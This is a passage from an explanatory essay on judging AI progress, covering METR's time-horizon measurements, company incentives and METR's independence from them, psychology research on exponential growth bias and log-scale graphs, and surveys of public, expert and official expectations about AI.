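The levels differ partly because real tasks can fail for reasons unrelated to their length, such as a researcher describing the goal badly or the agent lacking access to a file. Mythos Preview has a 50% horizon of 16 hours on METR's tests, and on the simple curve from earlier, its 80% horizon is a quarter of that, or 4 hours. If 15% of real requests failed whatever their length, the agent would have to succeed on 94% of the others to succeed on 80% overall. On the same curve, it could do that only for tasks of up to one hour. If 20% of requests failed in this way, the agent could not reach 80% however short the tasks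 were.

The number shrinks further because a company's researchers know their own code, while METR's testers are new to it. If the researchers work three times as fast, a task that takes a tester an hour takes them 20 minutes. Together, the two assumptions reduce 4 hours to 20 minutes, which is close to Naam's figure for OpenAI. The numbers in both assumptions are invented for illustration, but neither is extreme.

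Researchers may also judge success by a stricter standard than an automatic test. They may reject a program that would pass the test because it is hard to maintain or answers the wrong question. Employers care about that stricter standard, so it is still a mistake to read METR's 4 hours as a description of office work.

Researchers give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which could explain why success rates on real work rise slowly. The success rate can stay the same even though the agents are doing more. Grouping tasks by length removes only part of this effect, because a three-hour task can be routine or very difficult. The companies' figures could also overstate the agents' abilities if staff hand over only the tasks they expect an agent to manage.

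A company could settle much of this by giving every new model the same set of past requests. It could also have its own experts do some of the tasks to measure how long they take people, rather than guessing. Until someone publishes such data, Naam's figures are the better guide to how much work a company can hand over today, but a weaker guide to the speed of progress, because the tasks may change along with the models.

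### Witnesses with an interest in the answer

AI companies hold the best evidence about AI progress, and what people believe about that progress affects how much money the companies can raise. When METR published its study, Anthropic was planning an initial public offering for later in November that KSL said could be the largest ever. Investors will presumably pay more for a company whose technology is improving twice as fast. Tom's Hardware raised the same concern about financial incentives over Anthropic's unaudited June figures on code, which appeared days after the company filed to go public.

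Anthropic also warns about its own technology. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. A sceptic can reply that a warning about how powerful a product may become also advertises it. The incentive to exaggerate progress exists whether or not the warning is sincere.

The usual defence of this evidence is that some disclosures run against the companies' interests. OpenAI gains little from telling investors that its agents fail at more than half of its two-to-four-hour research tasks, and Anthropic weakened its own headline claim when it said that eightfold growth in code overstated the gain in productivity. Such admissions deserve more trust than boasts. Forecasters who expect the fastest progress have to account for OpenAI's failure rate in particular.

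METR's study is harder to classify, because its finding that progress had doubled could please investors but also drew attention to a risk report that had understated the acceleration. A company has a reason to understate its speed in a risk report, since faster progress calls for stronger safeguards, and a reason to overstate it when selling shares. Knowing whom a company produced a figure for therefore helps in judging whether the figure is likely to be too high or too low.

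### How independent METR is

METR's *Featured Research* states that METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, though companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and free tokens. For the Anthropic study, METR used the tokens mostly to analyse data. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR* reports that METR raised $71 million in donations in six months and takes no money from the companies whose models it evaluates or from their employees. Its donors include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and Pew Charitable Trusts.

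METR's social ties to the companies are closer. It began as a team at the Alignment Research Center, under the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano. Its founder and head, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, and other staff came from Anthropic. Some of its donors have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many people in that movement worry about AI. David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, has publicly criticised METR's connections with people and investors close to Anthropic.

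These ties could lead METR's staff to go easy on former colleagues, or to believe too readily that AI is accelerating because they already consider it dangerous. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. That makes it less likely that they found one because they were looking for it.

METR's record also suggests that it doesn't simply approve what Anthropic writes. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

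The main problem was a survey of Anthropic's staff about how they used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as negative. And it thought the argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it, which is what METR itself reported six months later.

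METR said it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if the report had been its only evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since, including its own tests of the model. METR also used unpublished information from Anthropic, which shared a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In the review, METR publicly criticized in detail a company that it depends on for access, and Anthropic afterwards gave it more access than before.

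That dependence is still a bigger weakness than the free tokens. METR could buy tokens with donations, but only the company can give it the test scores of an unreleased model. A company that dislikes a review can decline the next one, and evaluators know this without being told. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that researchers and evaluators had worried about the influence companies gain by controlling access and restricting publication.

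In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk teams have. This arrangement is separate from the study of acceleration and has stricter limits on what Anthropic may remove. METR can publish without prior approval, and Anthropic can redact only certain categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic відкрила шістьом дослідникам METR доступ рівня співробітників* reports that METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators station inspectors inside the largest banks.

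The comparison is too generous, because a bank can't choose its regulator or ask it to leave. Mowshowitz relays the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let elected officials see the full report without showing it to competitors. That would address McCandlish's objection to publication and let someone other than METR check the evidence.

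## Experiments on how people judge exponential growth

Most people guess far too low when they estimate what a given growth rate means several years ahead. Psychologists call this error exponential growth bias and have studied it since the 1970s, using examples such as pollution, pond weed, savings and epidemics. Even if Anthropic published everything it showed METR, readers would still have to make this kind of estimate.

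Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria ran the classic experiment, described in *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975). They showed people a pollution index with yearly values of 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 for 1970 to 1974, and asked what it would be in 1979. Each value is about 2.7 times the one before, so the correct answer is about 22,000. According to Teichman and Zamir (2022), 90% of the participants gave an answer less than half the correct one, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth.

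The participants did expect growth to compound, but by too small a factor. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, describe the earlier answers with a formula. If a series multiplies by e^b each year, people continue it as though it multiplied by α × e^(βb), where α is 1 or slightly more and β is usually below 0.2. The pollution index has b = 1, so someone with α = 1 and β = 0.2 would multiply 148 by only 1.22 each year and arrive at about 400 for 1979.

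In one study, giving people more data points did not improve their extrapolations of exponential growth. If the same holds for AI, adding newer models to a chart will not help readers who misjudged the earlier version.

Reversing the direction of the series helped more. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977), participants made much smaller errors with falling series than with rising ones. Many rising quantities can be restated as falling ones. For example, if chip performance per dollar grows 49% a year, the price of a given amount of performance falls by about a third a year.

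### Correcting the error and changing opinions

The COVID-19 pandemic let psychologists study how people judge a real exponential process that the public was following. In the second half of March 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast ran three online experiments with Americans recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. They reported the results in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (2020).

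In the first experiment, participants guessed the total number of US cases on each of the previous five days. Their average guesses rose almost in a straight line. The guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they understated the growth over the period by 45.7%. Conservatives understated the growth more than liberals did. Their guesses for the first three days were higher than liberals', so the difference was not simply that conservatives thought the epidemic was smaller.

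In the second experiment, half of the participants first read a three-sentence warning that many people wrongly imagine cases rising at a steady pace, and that US cases doubled every three days and kept doubling. Their guesses curved upwards more than the control group's, and they supported social distancing more strongly (p = 0.019).

In the third experiment, all participants were told the current number of cases and that it doubled every three days, and then estimated the number 15 days ahead. Cases would double five times in that period, so the correct answer was 32 times the current number. Half of the participants first had to estimate the number at three-day intervals. Their final estimates were 173% higher than those of participants who estimated only the final number, and they supported social distancing and a lockdown more strongly (p = 0.024).

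The third experiment is better evidence than the second that understanding growth can change opinions, because both of its groups had the same facts. In the second, the instruction also gave one group an alarming statistic the other did not get. In both experiments the effect on opinions was statistically significant, but not by a wide margin, and the paper does not give its size.

Earlier attempts to teach people to avoid the bias had mostly failed. Lammers and colleagues suggest that theirs worked because the virus was in the news every day and threatened people personally. If so, the same few sentences may be less effective for AI, which most people follow less closely.

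### Growth rates and doubling times

How a communicator states the growth rate also matters. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, Schonger and Sele (2020) tested 459 students at Swiss universities on 25 and 26 March 2020. They excluded STEM students and asked the rest to answer by intuition, without a calculator.

One of their questions described a country with 974 infected people, where the number grows by 26% a day. How many people will be infected in 30 days? The correct answer is

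974 × 1.26³⁰ = 999,253

The median answer was 15,000. Linear growth, with the first day's 253 new cases repeated every day, would have given about 8,600, so the typical student expected somewhat more than linear growth but far less than exponential growth. 15,000 would be right if cases grew by 9.5% a day.

Other students got the same question with a doubling time of three days instead of the growth rate. This makes the calculation much easier, because thirty days contain ten doublings, which multiply the starting number of 974 by 1,024 to give 997,376. Their median answer was 256,000, about a quarter of the correct answer but 17 times the other group's median. Of these students, 67% guessed too low, compared with 90% of the other group.

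The table gives the medians for this question and two others. The question in the last row is how many cases the country would avoid in 30 days by slowing the epidemic from the faster rate to the slower one.

| Question | Correct answer | Median with a growth rate | Median with a doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases at 9% a day (doubling every 8 days) | about 13,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Cases at 26% a day (doubling every 3 days) | about 1 million | 15,000 | 256,000 |
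| Cases avoided by slowing growth | about 985,000 | 8,600 | 82,000 |

The error was much larger for the faster growth. Under Wagenaar and Sagaria's formula with α = 1, the students who saw growth rates answered as if β were 0.63 at 9% a day and 0.39 at 26%, so no single correction factor would correct people's guesses. People may therefore also do worse with AI's input trends than with slower processes such as interest on savings.

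The students did worst when they had to compare two growth rates. Most of those who saw that question first gave an answer smaller than the difference between their answers to the other two questions. This matters for AI because forecasters who extend trends often disagree about the rate. METR's slowest and fastest doubling times differ by a factor of only 2.2, but the time horizons forecast from them differ by a factor of about 22 after two years.

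Asking about time worked better than asking about cases. Schonger and Sele asked two further groups how long the country would take to reach a million cases, and the median answer, 30 days, was exactly right. Only 42% of those who saw a growth rate and 21% of those who saw a doubling time overestimated how long it would take. A correct median doesn't mean that most students could calculate the answer, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. But the errors were no longer mostly underestimates of growth.

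People who forecast AI progress can apply both findings. "The time horizon doubles every four months" should be easier to grasp than "the time horizon grows by 700% a year", although they mean the same thing. If the horizon is five hours now, readers can also work out that it would take five doublings, or 20 months, to reach a 160-hour working month. That is probably easier than imagining how capable a model will be in 20 months.

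In *Intuition and exponential growth*, Schonger and Sele (2021) recommend estimating the doubling time from a percentage growth rate with the rule of 72, which divides 72 by the rate. For growth of 26% a day, the rule gives 2.8 days, close to the true value of three. But it fails for very fast growth. Training compute has grown by 400% a year, for which the rule gives about two months instead of the correct five. Forecasters should therefore use the exact formula when stating AI trends as doubling times.

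At the end of the experiment, the students saw the question about the fast-growing epidemic again and judged how other participants had answered it. Among those who estimated cases, 83% of the growth-rate group and 91% of the doubling-time group thought that most others had guessed too low. Most of them had guessed too low themselves. Schonger and Sele compare the bias to an optical illusion, which people still see after learning about it.

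Warning an audience that humans underestimate exponential growth therefore tells many of them what they already believe about other people. Working through a few doublings with them would probably help more.

### Reading linear and logarithmic graphs

Most people see AI trends as graphs, often with a logarithmic axis. In *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) showed 2,074 US residents a graph of American COVID-19 deaths up to 18 April 2020. About half saw a linear axis and the rest a logarithmic one. The researchers then asked whether deaths had increased more from 31 March to 6 April or from 6 to 12 April.

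The paper's regression results imply that about 84% of people shown the linear graph answered correctly, compared with 41% of those shown the logarithmic graph. On a similar question about an invented disease, which nobody could answer from the news, the figures were 92% and 10%. The 10% score suggests that people were misreading the logarithmic graph in the same way rather than guessing. On a logarithmic axis, the step from 100 to 200 is as tall as the step from 1,000 to 2,000, so a later increase can be larger and still look smaller.

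*Is my visualization better than yours?* (Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues, 2023) found the same misreading among 95 students in Lithuania. In one question, students had to read a value that lay halfway between the lines for 100 and 1,000. On a logarithmic axis, the halfway point is about 300, because 300 is three times 100 and roughly a third of 1,000. Only 42% chose 300, and many chose 500. With a linear axis, 86% got the value right. Computer science students read the logarithmic graph no better than language students.

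Scientists also have trouble with logarithmic axes. For *Logarithmic scales in ecological data presentation may cause misinterpretation*, Menge and colleagues (2018) tested professional ecologists. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues report that the ecologists interpreted graphs more accurately when the axes were linear.

People predict better with logarithmic axes than with linear ones. The Lithuanian students saw case numbers for three countries: one with a large outbreak, one with a small outbreak, and a third whose outbreak was following the large one a few days behind. When asked which of the other two the third country would come to resemble, 96% answered correctly with the logarithmic graph and 60% with the linear one, on which the early part of a large outbreak looks much like a small outbreak.

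In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021), Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues tested predictions more directly. They showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of an imaginary epidemic and asked them to predict the number of cases on day 30. They varied the type of axis and whether it went up to 1,000 or 10,000 cases. They also explained logarithmic axes beforehand, an explanation newspaper readers may not get.

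The volunteers underestimated growth less with logarithmic axes. For the slowest of the five epidemics, which grew by 31% a day on average, their predictions were close to correct. For the faster ones, they did worst with a linear axis that ran up to 10,000, where the curve they had to extend was squashed against the bottom. The range made no difference on a logarithmic axis.

In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) found that their 521 participants extended linear trends accurately but underestimated exponential ones. A logarithmic axis, mathematical knowledge and data without random scatter all reduced the error. Charts of AI progress usually have plenty of scatter, because models differ in size, design and purpose.

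Romano and colleagues reported results that seem to contradict these findings. They also asked people to predict the number of deaths one week later, and counted an answer as accurate if it fell within the 95% range of a statistical forecast. About 41% of the linear group met that standard, compared with 30% of the logarithmic group, whose predictions tended to be too high.

This is probably because US deaths were no longer growing exponentially. The statistical model behind the accepted range extends recent data in a straight line on a linear axis, and its central forecast of 55,791 was close to the actual 54,256, so people who extended the linear graph with a ruler would have done well. Whether an axis helps people predict depends on whether the growth that looks straight on it continues.

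Logarithmic axes can also lead people to overestimate growth. When the Lithuanian students estimated future case numbers, those with the linear graph guessed too low, while those with the logarithmic graph guessed too high. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues point out that someone could exploit this by choosing whichever axis suits their message.

The evidence that the axis changes people's opinions is weaker than the evidence that it changes their understanding. Romano and colleagues report that the linear group worried more about the health crisis and wanted businesses to stay closed for longer, but was less supportive of closing them in the first place and less willing to wear masks. These differences were significant at the 5% level only after statistical adjustments. None was significant at that level in a direct comparison of the two randomly assigned groups.

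The adjustments are questionable because they included how well people understood the graph, which itself depended on the axis they saw. Other studies disagree about whether the axis affects policy preferences. Ryan and Evers (2021) asked people to predict cases in four countries from linear or logarithmic graphs, and Romano and colleagues cite an earlier version of that work as confirming that it does. Romano and colleagues also cite a Canadian study by Sevi and colleagues that found no effect on support for confinement.

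### Which axis to use for AI

METR's time horizons show why the choice of axis is awkward. Suppose a chart with a linear axis is 16 centimetres tall, with Mythos Preview's 16 hours at the top. GPT-4o's 5-minute horizon, from May 2024, is less than a millimetre above the bottom, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon, from February 2025, is one centimetre above it. Almost the whole history since 2019 looks like a flat line, followed by a rise of 15 centimetres in little more than a year. A reader can see the steep rise but not that the growth had been going on for years.

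On a logarithmic axis that starts at two seconds, GPT-4o is about halfway up, and the rise from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Mythos Preview spans only 4.3 centimetres. This scale lets specialists compare the pace of progress in different years and look for a bend in the line, but progress looks slow and steady to a reader who mistakes the axis for a linear one. In the Lithuanian experiment, 52% of those with the logarithmic graph thought that two increases of very different sizes were the same.

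Linear and logarithmic graphs are both accurate, but researchers disagree about which to use. Romano and colleagues want the media and governments to use linear graphs, at least by default. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues recommend linear graphs for describing past growth and logarithmic ones for warning about future growth. An article about AI usually has to do both, so it may need both graphs, with the doubling time stated in words.

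A short explanation can help too. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues showed participants two slides on how to read their graph, then repeated the questions with extra labels and gridlines on the graph. On the question about the halfway point, computer science students with the logarithmic graph improved from 35% correct to 89%, but language students only from 50% to 58%. On the question about which country the third one would follow, students with the linear graph improved from 61% to 93%.

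The experiment had no group that tried again without the slides, so part of the improvement may have come from having a second attempt. The language students also improved less, which is discouraging for efforts to reach the general public with a caption.

### Misjudging growth and doubting it

These experiments alone don't support the claim, sometimes made by people who expect rapid AI progress, that scepticism comes from a failure to grasp exponentials. Schonger and Sele told their students how fast the cases grew and asked them to assume that the growth would continue for 30 days, so anyone who answered 15,000 had made a mistake. Nobody can set such a rule for AI, where the main dispute is whether the growth will continue and what curve it will follow. A person who expects less than the trend implies may have misjudged the arithmetic, or may understand it and doubt that the trend will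 hold.

Psychologists have suggested that people expect steep trends to level off because they have learned that growth usually slows down. This habit produces wrong answers to laboratory questions with a fixed growth rate, but it is often sensible outside the laboratory. Schonger and Sele note that most exponential processes run into limits, so a curve that levels off may be a better long-run model. They also object to using "linear thinker" as an insult, because it wrongly implies that all growth is either linear or exponential.

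In March 2020, Lammers and colleagues told participants that US Covid-19 cases doubled every three days and kept doubling. That growth rate was useful as a warning but would have been a very poor forecast for the next month. Anyone who extrapolated it for another month would have expected a thousandfold increase. In the week to 25 April, deaths rose from 39,014 to 54,256, a doubling time of about 15 days. Deaths lag behind cases and the two series can differ, but the slowdown was very large. It came after people had changed their behaviour and governments had closed businesses, partly because of warnings about such rapid growth.

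The same problem affects the survey evidence on AI. For example, experts and members of the public surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected time horizons to grow more slowly in 2026 than METR's faster trend implied. Either exponential growth bias or a considered view that the recent acceleration would not last could explain the low forecasts, and the forecasts alone aren't enough to tell which.

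The participants in these experiments also differ from many of the people AI forecasters want to convince. They were mostly students or online volunteers, and the Swiss students had to answer without a calculator. A minister has advisers who can do the calculation in seconds. Intuition may still matter, since officials decide which briefings to take seriously before anyone calculates anything. Hutzler and colleagues argue that politicians may not follow scientific advice that contradicts their gut feeling, though their volunteers were not politicians.

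None of the experiments described here used AI trends. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* (2022), by Berg, Lungu and colleagues, is the nearest thing to a survey of the field. It is a plan for a systematic review that had found 11 experiments by February 2022, but it excluded studies on subjects other than infectious disease, so it would have missed any on AI. The results plausibly apply to AI, because the bias has appeared with many kinds of quantity, but the bias could be much larger or smaller for an unfamiliar measure such as the time horizon.

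A direct test would need two questions. The first would tell people to assume that the time horizon is 16 hours and doubles every four months, and ask what it will be in two years. The correct answer is 1,024 hours, about half a working year. Someone who added 16 hours every four months would say 112. The second question would ask whether they believe the doubling will continue. A person who answers 1,024 to the first question and no to the second has no exponential growth bias for a forecaster to correct.

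## Surveys of what the public, officials and experts expect and whom they trust

Americans surveyed in 2018 expected AI to match human abilities decades sooner than AI researchers did. In a 2026 survey, members of the public expected slower progress than experts did. The public may have become more sceptical, but the two surveys also asked different questions of different groups of people. Either difference can change a forecast by decades.

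### Did the public change its mind?

The political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran the 2018 survey of 2,000 people and published it in 2019 through GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. They defined high-level machine intelligence as machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. The median answers put its likelihood at 54% by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* also combines the answers into a single forecast, which reaches 50% in 2026. The same method had given 2061 for AI researchers.

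The researchers had been asked about a harder milestone, machines that outperform all humans at every task. Zhang and Dafoe doubted that this difference explained the 35-year gap, and pointed to a 2017 pilot survey in which Americans also gave early dates. But the pilot asked about AI as intelligent as an average human, which is also an easier standard, so it can't show how the public would have answered the researchers' question.

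Some of the public's answers were probably close to guesses. The quartiles repeat a few values, such as 30%, 50%, 70% and 88%, which suggests that respondents picked from a short list of ranges. Someone with no idea might well pick the middle range for ten years ahead, and would then count as giving AI a 50% chance by 2028.

In its spring 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when an AI model would succeed on 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median forecast was 2037 among the public, 2030 among experts and 2028 among superforecasters. In the panel's first rounds, summarised by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the public also predicted less use of AI than experts did. Experts expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US working hours by 2030, while the public expected 10%. Experts expected driverless cars to make 20% of ride-hailing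 trips in 2030, and the public expected 12%.

Different definitions can't explain the reversal, because they imply the opposite order. A machine that does almost every economically relevant task better than the median human could presumably also do an eight-hour programming task. Anyone who expects a machine to do the programming task in 2037 should therefore expect the more general machine even later, well after 2026.

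Differences in question format and respondents could explain it, though. Zhang and Dafoe asked for probabilities at fixed dates, while the institute asked for a year. The institute weighted its public group to match the US population, but the group consists largely of people who had been especially engaged in earlier studies and who may think harder about forecasts than ordinary respondents do. Measuring how far opinion has moved would require asking a similar sample the 2018 question again.

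The panel's answers are hard to reconcile with each other. The public's median forecast of a 3-hour 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 implied a doubling in about eight months, but its median forecast of 8 hours by 2037 implied only one doubling every seven years after that. The experts' medians also imply a sudden slowdown, to about one doubling every three years. If the horizon had kept doubling every seven months, METR's long-run rate, it would have reached 8 hours in the autumn of 2027, earlier than any of the three groups expected.

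The institute has asked more than once how important AI will be by 2040, using a ten-level scale. The public's average rose from 7.18 to 7.25, the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. On this measure, the gap between the public and the two specialist groups has recently widened because the specialists' ratings rose while the public's barely changed.

A Quinnipiac University poll from 19 to 23 March 2026 found that 51% of Americans thought AI was developing faster than they had expected (Newsmax, *Quinnipiac Poll*, 2026). This finding is about their past expectations, and many of them may still expect a slowdown.

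The experts' higher expectations may still be too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes from scores on a hard programming test that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Even if experts agreed on how fast AI will progress, they would still disagree considerably about its economic effects. Karger and Kuusela (2026), in a working paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, find that this disagreement comes mainly from different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less from different views of the pace.

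### Will it happen, yes or no?

The Swedish public looks far more sceptical than Americans did in 2018. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports a survey of 1,026 Swedes, conducted between June and October 2024. The researchers invited a random sample of 4,046 adults, and about a quarter took part. Only 28.4% thought AI would lead to computers or robots that could do all types of jobs as well as humans, which the researchers treat as artificial general intelligence. About one in eight expected this within ten years.

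The Swedes' 28.4% should not be compared with the Americans' 54%, because the Swedes had to choose between "will" and "will not", while the Americans gave a probability. If every Swede thought AGI was 40% likely, all of them would reasonably choose "will not" and the survey would record 0%.

Fors Connolly and colleagues also suspect that their wording made people more sceptical. They asked about jobs, and AI researchers had given a date 69 years later when asked about occupations than when asked about tasks. In the Swedish survey, more people (33.9%) expected superintelligent machines beyond human control than expected machines that could do every job. This is odd, since a superintelligent machine should be able to do at least any office job. Respondents may have thought of plumbers and nurses when they read "all types of jobs", or they may have treated each question separately.

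### A share of votes reported as a chance

The difference between a share of people and a probability also led to a dispute about the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. In one of its first questions, the institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and outcompetes any human software engineer. The institute reported in November 2025 that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance.

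The question in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) survey was actually "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario in 2030 as the best match for progress up to then. Yarrow Bouchard objected to the report in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), comparing it to confusing a candidate's predicted share of the vote with the chance of winning. A candidate expected to get 55% of the vote may be 80% or 90% likely to win.

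The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, works through how far apart the numbers can be. In a slightly simplified version of the example, an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. The expert expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it anyway if it doesn't. The expected share is then

0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 0.36

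so this expert should answer 36%. On the same assumptions, an expert who answered 23% would think rapid progress only about 4% likely. If the expert thought the panel would be unanimous and right, an answer of 23% would mean a 23% chance. Nobody knows what the real experts assumed, or how many of them noticed what the question was. It ran to three and a half pages, and one superforecaster on the panel later admitted that he had misread it.

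The institute defended the design on the grounds that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but it will be able to count the panel's votes and score the forecasts. It also argued that the error had no large effect on the report's five main findings, because several pieces of evidence supported each one. Those are fair points, though they justify asking the question more than they justify the headline. The institute corrected both the report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP* (2025), which now state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. titotal would rather ask for the probability directly and add a second question that can be scored.

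The public's average answer to the same question was 26%, higher than the experts', although the public expected slower progress than the experts did on most other questions. The confusing wording might explain the higher answer too.

Bouchard also objected that panelists had no option for less progress than the slow scenario, in which AI can do about half of all freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher. The correction doesn't address this. One of the report's authors replied that a panelist who expected less could still choose "slow" as the best match, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened. But an ambitious lowest option could still raise people's expectations, and the institute couldn't measure by how much because it used only one version of the question.

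The way a question is asked can change the answers enormously. Bouchard cites an earlier survey by the institute about the risk of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when people gave a percentage. When they gave odds, after seeing examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, it was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. According to the report, this is a particular problem with very small probabilities. Forecasts of AI in 2030 are probably less sensitive to how the question is asked, but a change of a few percentage points between surveys with different wording is very weak evidence that expectations have changed.

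### Distrust of AI, of companies and of forecasts

Surveys find widespread distrust of AI, but almost all of their questions concern the reliability of AI products or the behaviour of companies and governments. The distrust they find is therefore weak evidence that people disbelieve forecasts of rapid progress.

The most detailed recent figures come from a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, conducted from 17 to 23 February 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. It also reports that 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in 2024 (Pew Research Center, *American Trends Panel Wave 187*, 2026).

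The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* reports that 21% of respondents to the Quinnipiac poll trusted AI-generated information most or almost all of the time. Only 5% thought that organisations representing their interests were driving AI's development.

| Survey | Question | Result | What the answer is about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, March 2026 | How often do you trust AI-generated information? | 21% most or almost all of the time | products |
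| Quinnipiac, March 2026 | Do organisations that represent your interests drive AI development? | 5% yes, 47% no | companies' conduct |
| Pew, February 2026 | How confident are you that companies will develop and use AI responsibly? | 59% not too much or not at all | companies' conduct |
| Pew, February 2026 | How confident are you that the government will regulate AI effectively? | 67% not too much or not at all | government's conduct |

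None of these questions measures whether people think a company's prediction is likely to come true. A person can distrust a company because they believe its predictions. CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) describes a May survey of 2,064 adults in which large majorities thought that AI companies were promoting AI to give themselves more power and to replace human workers. Replacing workers is a worrying plan only if AI can do their jobs. Similarly, someone who finds factual errors in a chatbot's answers may still expect the next version to be much better.

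The questions about companies' leaders have the same limitation. Johnson (2026) writes in *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* that most American voters don't trust AI leaders to make decisions in society's best interests, which is a judgment about motives. The wording of YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI* (2026) is broader and leaves respondents to decide whether "trustworthy" means honest, competent or well-meaning. Even on honesty, a chief executive could score equally badly with people who think the company exaggerates and people who think it hides how fast its AI is improving.

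Questions about the speed of AI progress are more relevant to the forecasts. In Pew's survey, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly. In an October AP-NORC poll, 64% said "too fast", according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). Most people who give this answer presumably accept that AI is advancing, but they may disagree with a forecaster about how fast, because even slow progress could be too fast for schools or lawmakers to keep up with.

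It's also unclear what respondents have in mind when they hear "AI". When Pew asked for the first type of AI that came to mind, 29% named chatbots, 8% mentioned robots or science fiction, and fewer than 0.5% named AI agents. METR's time horizons measure what agents can do, so respondents may be judging a different technology from the one in the forecasts.

In 2018, Zhang and Dafoe asked how much confidence people had in various groups to develop AI in the public's interest. About half had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers, compared with 44% for technology companies. The gap was small, the survey predates ChatGPT, and the question was again about conduct. Trust in independent evaluators such as METR is harder to measure, because an interviewer would first have to explain what the evaluators do. People would probably answer differently if METR were described as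 "a nonprofit that tests AI models" than if it were described as "a nonprofit that relies on AI companies for access", though both descriptions are accurate.

Wording matters less for the overall mood. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five recent surveys. In a Pew survey that offered a middle answer, 37% chose it, and only 9% chose the positive answer in both that survey and one by Gallup. But every survey had more negative answers than positive ones. We would need a similar set of surveys about forecasts to know whether people's belief in forecasts is as stable.

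### What local officials expected

Much less is known about officials. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected officials from American counties, towns and cities in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and 504 in 2023, after it. The share who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%, and the share who expected it to be positive fell from 37% to 22%.

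Support for government regulation rose from 56% to 74% overall, from 43% to 68% among Republicans, and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. But an official can support regulation without expecting rapid progress. The most popular policy was stricter data privacy rules, which 80% thought would be beneficial, and such rules make sense even if AI stops improving.

More than half of the local officials (52%) said they would feel inadequately informed if they had to make decisions about AI, while 30% felt adequately informed. Most (57%) thought they were unlikely to make any such decisions in the next few years. The lack of information matters for forecasters because an official who feels uninformed has to rely on someone else's judgement, but Hatz and colleagues' main results don't show whose. The results also can't be applied to national legislators in 2026, who have heard far more about AI and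 often have specialist staff.

### Opinions that go together

Most of these surveys record opinions at one moment, so they can show that two opinions tend to go together but not that one causes the other. In the CBS News survey from May, people who doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI were especially likely to expect job losses. Fear for their jobs may have made them impatient with the government, or distrust of the government may have made them expect the worst. People in insecure jobs might also be more likely to hold both opinions.

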